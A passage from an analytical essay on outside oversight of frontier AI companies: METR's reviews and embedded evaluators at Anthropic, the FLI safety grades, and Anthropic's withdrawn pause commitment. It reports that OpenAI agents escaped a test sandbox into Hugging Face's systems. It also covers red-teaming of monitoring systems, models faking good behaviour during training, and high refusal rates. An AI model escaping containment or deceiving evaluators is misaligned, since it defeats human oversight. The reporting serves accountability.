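Four agreements in a row could mean that the risks were low or that METR hesitates to contradict a company that gives it access. The May review is evidence against the second explanation. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR found the sample too small and the questions badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research.

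In the March review, METR likewise based some of its confidence on Opus 4.6 having been on public sale for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence about a model already in use, but it can't help decide whether to release one. If a dangerous model had gone on sale in February, a review in March would have come too late to prevent its release.

Anthropic clearly changed its text in response to these reviews. In both March and May, METR had already seen or discussed revisions and expected Anthropic to publish them. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The reviews may also have affected Anthropic's analysis. METR had complained that the February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it,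 and by August Anthropic was estimating the size of that speed-up. Anthropic might have done this without METR's criticism, since by then the question was hard to avoid.

There is less evidence that companies have changed their conduct. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic stop putting unnecessary pressure on its models' written reasoning, and reported that Anthropic had suggested steps towards this for future models. METR also tests the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents, which gives the companies something more definite to fix than a weak argument. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which they also found several vulnerabilities.

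### Four companies in one report

Reviews of a single developer give customers and rivals little to compare it with. In November 2025 METR proposed to assess the whole industry regularly, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of METR's main lines of work. The first result, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, came out in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

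Each company gave METR access to the most capable model it was using internally at the time, including the model's raw chain of thought. Tests run shortly before release miss this internal use. The companies also shared non-public evidence about how well they could control their agents. METR combined this evidence with a survey of 349 technical workers about their use of AI. In its report, METR assessed whether agents inside the companies had the means, the motive and the opportunity to cause harm deliberately.

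METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four. According to METR's account, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could reveal but had no editorial control over its conclusions. METR added that, except where the report said otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. That statement lets readers assume that the report's omissions mostly don't hide anything important, which they can't assume about the US centre's unpublished tests.

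Elon Musk's xAI did not take part, nor did any Chinese developer. Amazon did not either, although METR names it among the companies it has previously worked with on pilot assessments. None of them is publicly known to have lost customers, staff or investors by staying out. This is unsurprising, because an absent company gets no bad verdict for anyone to react to, while the four participants exposed themselves to criticism. METR could put more pressure on companies to take part by regularly publishing the names of those that decline. Customers could then distinguish a refusal from the lack of an invitation, but a non-profit that depends on voluntary access may not want to begin its relationship with a new company by shaming it.

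### From agent incidents to embedded evaluators

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 supported the case for giving evaluators closer access. Several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cyber tests and found signs that some of its agents might have reached the internet too. It stopped all such tests the same day, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Irregular, its partner in the tests, opened its own investigation, and Anthropic began talks with METR.

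METR also helped investigate the OpenAI incident. Its staff read thousands of logs on company laptops, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026)). On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident and on similar patterns across the industry. An investigation like this is closer to an audit than to a model test, because rerunning the model cannot show who noticed the problem, how long they took to react, or whether anyone ignored a warning.

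In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea, but by the middle of October OpenAI had not published its own plan.

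Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team has. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The announcement also fulfilled a pledge Anthropic had made in signing the White House accord, to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

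The company set out two tests for its evaluators. They must have the expertise to assess frontier models, which includes knowing how an evaluation can mislead. For example, a model may fake good behaviour because it believes it is in training. Evaluators must also be independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

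Accenture meets the second test least well. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture may be large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a reason to want them to trust the models.

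### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's most extensive assessment of Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews, whereas it had interviewed one person for the 2025 review. It also studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

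METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Such a finding could matter to rivals and governments, because a company whose models speed up its own research can build a lead that is hard to catch, and reputation is a weak deterrent for a company with a decisive lead.

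In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

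This is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a method for faster AI research could make the race worse. But the secrecy also prevents readers from checking METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgment, and METR admits that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. In 2025 METR had called Anthropic's redactions relatively small. A year later it had far better access but could show the public a smaller share of the evidence it relied on.

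METR was still able to expose one discrepancy that outsiders could not have found. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the version METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was slightly below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

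Anthropic's public sentence may well have been true, but it sounded more certain and reassuring than the company was in private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

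This resembles the London grocer's short weight more than outright fraud, and reputation punishes such things poorly. Nobody is publicly known to have stopped buying from Anthropic or investing in it over the difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2". METR did raise the chance of detection, which would have been close to zero without access to the private report.

### Who chooses, pays, publishes and can end the arrangement

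A week after the October announcement, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026) reported open questions about the science of evaluation and the independence of the evaluators in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can take away.

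Anthropic chooses its evaluators. The criticism METR has published suggests that Anthropic chose well in that case, but nothing obliges it to do so again. A company under pressure before a risky release could choose the evaluator likely to be most lenient. Using several evaluators reduces this danger only if they all see the same evidence and publish their findings. Hugging Face would bring a different interest to the task because it was the victim of a competitor's runaway agents. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

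METR's funding is the strongest part of its claim to independence. It refuses money from AI companies, including Anthropic, and donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who lost business if they reported pollution honestly, METR would lose no income by upsetting Anthropic.

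METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. This is a fair criticism, although evaluators without such ties may know much less, because the people who understand frontier models mostly know one another. METR may also soon have to judge one of its donors, because the British institute has said it intends to have METR review the accident in the institute's own cyber tests.

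Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. In *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian report on the announcement, Сизов (2026) writes that the company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

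The November assessment had looser terms, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. This may be because the work started two months before the announcement. If the narrower categories apply from now on, METR's next assessment should reveal more of its evidence. If it doesn't, either the categories are wider than they sound or the most useful evidence happens to fall within them.

METR's right to describe the redactions is valuable because a company that could hide both a bad finding and the fact that it had hidden one would risk nothing. METR can report that its conclusion depends on missing evidence, or that it disagrees with the decision to remove that evidence. The British institute's weak point was the low probability that a finding would reach anyone who could act on it. METR's terms raise that probability considerably, at least for its conclusions.

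Either side can presumably end the arrangement, and Anthropic can do so simply by taking back six laptops. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The main difference is that a bank cannot remove its examiners. METR would also lose something if Anthropic ended the arrangement, because its assessments are valuable because of its access. That gives METR a reason for restraint even though no money changes hands.

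Anthropic would still have something to lose by ending the arrangement. It announced the arrangement publicly, so people would notice if METR's team left, and METR could explain why. Investors might care, among others. In October Anthropic was preparing for a stock market flotation at an expected value of more than $2 trillion and was under pressure to show that safety problems would not disrupt it. Its presentation to investors that week covered its safety measures at length. A public break with METR would have been awkward then. This pressure may weaken once a company has its investors' money.

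The size of METR's staff limits how many companies it can place evaluators in. Its website lists 25 technical staff, so six people at Anthropic are about a quarter of them. Teams of the same size at the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 of the 25 and leave almost no one to do research or compare the results. METR's new funding will help, but adding people who can judge a frontier developer's work takes time. METR must also keep four competitors' information secure at once. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, but it believes they reached no sensitive information.

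Better access will not settle every question either. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make standard claims about the risk of losing control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. An embedded evaluator can establish whether a company ran the test it promised, but whether the test shows that the model is safe remains a matter of judgment, and it is hard to build a reputation system on opaque judgments. This is also why the redactions matter so much, since other experts cannot improve on METR's reasoning without seeing the evidence.

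### When rivals test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of outside check in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Both companies published their findings in August.

In one set of tests for false statements, OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. Customers could use these findings more easily than METR's judgments about catastrophic risk, because the findings compared named models that were on sale.

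A rival developer has the expertise that Anthropic asks of an evaluator, needs no fee, and has a strong motive to look for faults. That motive also makes its criticism suspect, and two companies that test each other may both be lenient in the hope of similar treatment. Publishing their findings at the same time gives some protection, since neither company can adjust its verdict after reading the other's.

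The exercise covered much less than METR's work at Anthropic. Neither company had access to the other's internal models, records or staff, so neither could have discovered a skipped test or a private estimate that differed from the public one. Neither would be likely to give a competitor employee-like access, because the competitor would learn its most valuable secrets. The two companies also remained commercial rivals, and that August Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over what it called a breach of its terms, though it said it would keep allowing access for safety tests.

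An evaluator like METR could in principle tell each company whether its rivals are keeping their promises without revealing how the rivals' models work. To do that, it would need to work inside several companies on similar terms, but in October 2026 it had that kind of access at only one.

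## Public grades and Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published report cards on which outside experts give each leading AI company a letter grade for safety. These are simpler to read than METR's long arguments about what a model might do. No law or contract penalizes a company for a bad grade, so the grades help to show whether public judgment alone changes what companies do. Anthropic's record bears on this question because it has had the best grade, alone or jointly, in every edition, yet it withdrew one of its best-known safety promises in February 2026.

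### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute's researchers gathered evidence on 37 indicators of responsible conduct, grouped into six domains. Most of the evidence came from public research papers, company policies, system cards, test results and news reports. Companies could add to it by answering a survey about matters they seldom publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers.

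Seven experts then volunteered to grade the companies, among them Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager of Oxford. Each expert graded every company in each domain against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on) and averaged them across the experts. It publishes the averages but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

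| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

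The industry scores lowest on existential safety, which concerns whether a company could keep much more capable systems under control. The six domains seem to count about equally toward the overall score, since the plain average of Anthropic's domain grades is 2.55, close to its published score of 2.66. A low grade in existential safety therefore has a limited effect on the overall score, and a company with no convincing plan to control its future models can make up for it by publishing a lot about its present ones.

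### Four editions of grades

The 2024 grades come from IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives the grades for summer 2025.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
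| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Small differences in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in 2026, scoring 0.02 below the 2.3 required for a C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

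The institute has also added companies and revised its indicators between editions, so a company's grade can change even if its conduct has not. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year, more likely because the indicators, the evidence or the graders' standards shifted than because its safety work improved and then declined within months. The top companies' score changes are easier to believe because they are gradual. Between the two summer editions, OpenAI's score rose by 0.18 and Google DeepMind's by 0.25, while Anthropic's hardly changed.

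### What the grades changed

The institute openly says it wants to make safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It promotes the results as a contest, as in the title of its press release, Hardin (2025), *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. The press has taken a similar approach. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, wrote of the winter edition that companies would not want to stick this report card on the fridge.

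Yet the 2026 edition contains strong evidence that the pressure has not worked on the promises that matter most. The reviewers found that the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, told Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their pauses depend on what competitors do, while Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs altogether.

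Meta's overall grade nevertheless rose from D to D+, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. Anthropic's score was 0.02 higher than a year before. This is partly because a pledge to pause is only part of one of the index's six domains. If the domains count equally, lowering Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks by a full letter would have reduced its score by about 0.17, to 2.49, which is still a C+ and still first place. The reviewers noted in their comments that Anthropic had withdrawn its promise, but a customer who saw only the grade would not learn this.

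Ranking companies also does little to stop them from lowering their standards together. A customer who always buys from the best-graded company gives that company a reason to stay ahead of the others, but it can stay ahead while promising less than before if the others also promise less. A large buyer could prevent this by refusing to deal with any company whose absolute grade is below, say, a B, though no company would currently qualify.

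There is no public evidence that any company has changed a safety practice because of its grade. Five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller safety frameworks before the 2026 edition, but the Future of Life Institute itself connects these with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Its recommendations to each company could provide better evidence, because they describe specific changes that outsiders could look for in later editions. For instance, it advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group, and Google DeepMind to clarify who can halt a release without the chief executive's agreement. If a company made several of the recommended changes soon after the institute asked, and had no legal reason to, the index would deserve some of the credit.

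### Objections to the index

The grades, like the scores for compliance with the White House pledges, mainly measure what companies say about themselves. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the grades do not certify how safely a given model performs in use. A bank, for example, can learn very little from a C+ about whether a model will leak its clients' data.

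A single letter grade also covers very different kinds of conduct. In 2026 the reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. According to Krishan, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. The reported link is a serious matter, but it has almost nothing to do with whether Anthropic tests its models properly, and readers cannot tell from the overall grade how much it counted.

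The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns on AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. Its chair, the physicist Max Tegmark, said in 2024 that the purpose of the index "is not to shame anybody". In July 2026 he told Krishan that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" and that only binding standards could work. Four months later he signed a public statement against Anthropic. A company with a poor grade can cite this record to dismiss the result as advocacy.

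The grades give some reason to think otherwise. Outside experts award them, and they put Anthropic first shortly before Tegmark denounced it, which would be surprising if he controlled the outcome. But the institute selects the companies, the indicators, the evidence and the experts. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether the campaigners on the panel graded more harshly than the academics. Publishing the individual grades, even without names, would partly answer the objection.

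### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was published in September 2023 and defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did, and Anthropic's changelog for the policy describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

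Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy now separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from the more demanding ones it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the more demanding measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists its remaining promises about slowing down, which concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

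| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until it has reduced risk at least as much as they have |
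| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Nong told Krishan that Anthropic would consider pausing only if its competitors did the same. That summary leaves out the first row. The promises do not cover the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic may then continue even if it cannot show that the risk is under control, but it must explain in its published risk reports why it thinks the benefits justify this.

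The second promise is a form of conditional cooperation, the strategy that makes sense in a stag hunt. It depends on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in. Outsiders will have even less. Under the old rule, evidence that Anthropic had trained a model without the required safeguards would have been enough to show that it had broken its word. Now an outsider would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic was and how careful every competitor had been. The change therefore makes a breach less likely, but also harder to detect unless an evaluator has access to several companies at once.

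In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must get an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. METR's 2026 reviews are part of this effort. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

### Whether the reason was a good one

Anthropic's reason for dropping the commitment was a collective action problem. It wrote that if one developer paused while the rest went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

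In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) listed three further difficulties. First, its danger levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company. A report by the think tank RAND concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from intelligence agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its highest safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

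Critics answered that a promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it under competition. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that governments might not act. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers considered the change a breach of Anthropic's commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Mowshowitz also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. The index's experts urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitment. Russell said companies across the industry were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description goes further than the text of Anthropic's policy.

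Anthropic announced, explained and recorded its decision to drop the pause commitment, and there is no public evidence that it had by then trained a model the old rule would have forbidden. This differs from a merchant breaking a contract, but the difference matters little to anyone relying on the promise. If a company can withdraw a commitment as soon as it expects the commitment to become burdensome, rivals have no reason to expect the commitment to constrain the company.

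Anthropic says its 2023 policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If one company's promise encouraged others to follow, withdrawing it probably weakened that encouragement. A public commitment to stop can do some good even when no other company has made one, because it makes each rival more confident that it would not be alone in showing restraint. But Anthropic was not the first to retreat. In 2025, OpenAI made its own framework depend partly on competitors' conduct.

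### Who reacted, and who did not

Customers did not visibly react. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent, but no evidence links the slowdown to the safety policy, and few companies of that size could have kept up the earlier pace. Some customers may have left without saying why, but if so, new ones more than replaced them.

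In the same month that it dropped the pause commitment, according to Krishan, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use its models without restrictions and lost the contract. This is the best-documented case of Anthropic losing a customer over its safety rules, and it happened because the company kept a promise. As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic lost no business for withdrawing the pause commitment.

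Over a thousand people who work on AI signed a public statement that summer, but it was not aimed at Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The list had grown to 1,386 names by mid-September and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They also wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to the reason Anthropic had given in February. The statement shows that many employees wanted more restraint, but they did not accuse their employers of breaking a promise.

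In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that staff do discipline AI companies, in a way outsiders seldom see. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is the clearest account of reputation working between AI developers, and it is plausible because they all want the same few people. But Amodei names no practice and no company, and he has an interest in the claim being believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice they do not much care about. The method also works best for practices that recruits can see and describe, unlike a conditional promise about future models.

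Competitors responded to Anthropic's later proposals, though not to its withdrawal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower development because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, the other leading developers quickly endorsed the idea, but two days before the essay, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued against slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares.

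The strongest public criticism came just before that sale, on 18 November, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), calls the signatories a rare coalition. Besides Tegmark, they include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also highlights Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. By 24 November more than 1,000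 people had signed, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The statement says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", but the company had published the new policy with an explanation and newspapers had covered it. It also singles out the company with the best safety grade when several others had done the same or worse, on the grounds that only Anthropic benefits from a reputation for safety. That is a fair reason to hold a company to its word, but it spares developers that never claim to be careful, and companies may respond by promising less. The organisers may also have a conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, was advising Anthropic's competitor xAI in 2025, and one of xAI's co-founders signed the statement.

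Investors still bought Anthropic's shares when it went public on 19 November, the day after the open letter appeared. The company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest flotation ever. The valuation was below the $2 trillion or more expected in October, but Anthropic had reported an operating loss in between, which would matter more to most investors than the letter. The letter also came too late to influence many of them. If it cost Anthropic anything, the amount was too small to see, even though a company with a reputation for safety should be unusually vulnerable to bad publicity on the eve of its flotation.

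### The training delay

On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

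Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 percent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

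Both judgments may be right. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor is three months, six weeks is half of it, a large loss for one company. The world gains much less, since competitors carry on and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime. The estimate therefore partly supports the company's February argument that slowing down alone does little good. Lifland and his colleagues instead conclude from the same difficulty that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

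The 14-day wait drew harsher criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei has offered to slow to 85. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between that and 14 days is a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic would accept waiting if its competitors had to wait too.

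Parekh, citing Reuters, writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day the delay was announced. The company was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO price of $83, so the rise added roughly $130 billion to its value. This doesn't show that the market rewards caution, because large movements were common. The shares had fallen below $83 the week before and had recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement. The rise does suggest that a company can announce a modest delay without alarming its shareholders, which some executives may have doubted.

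Public criticism may have led Anthropic to delay the training, but the order of events fits other explanations at least as well. Anthropic announced the costly delay within two weeks of the fiercest attack by experts and campaigners on its dropped promise. In the announcement, on 30 November, Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had decided on the delay "recently". Since the training was due to start that month, managers may well have made the decision before the critics' statement appeared.

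They also had other reasons to slow down. Amodei had argued for it in September, and METR's November assessment had drawn attention to how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Lotz points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that power in Washington was about to change hands and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that expects regulation has an interest in looking responsible before legislators start writing it. Amodei's explanation, that the safeguards were not yet good enough, could also be true.

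The experts behind the index wanted Anthropic to restore its unconditional promise, and it has not announced that it will. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors when it next revised its policy, on 8 July, but that was a day after the press reported the grades, too soon for the revision to be a response. The six-week delay restrains Anthropic only for as long as it chooses, whereas the old commitment would have applied when stopping would have hurt the company most.

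Years of grades, letters and complaints may still have made it easier for people inside Anthropic to argue for a delay, and Amodei would have little reason to say so. Dated internal records could show when managers first discussed the delay and what they were worried about. METR's embedded evaluators are among the few outsiders who might be able to see those records.

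## The 2026 White House accord and company-hired auditors

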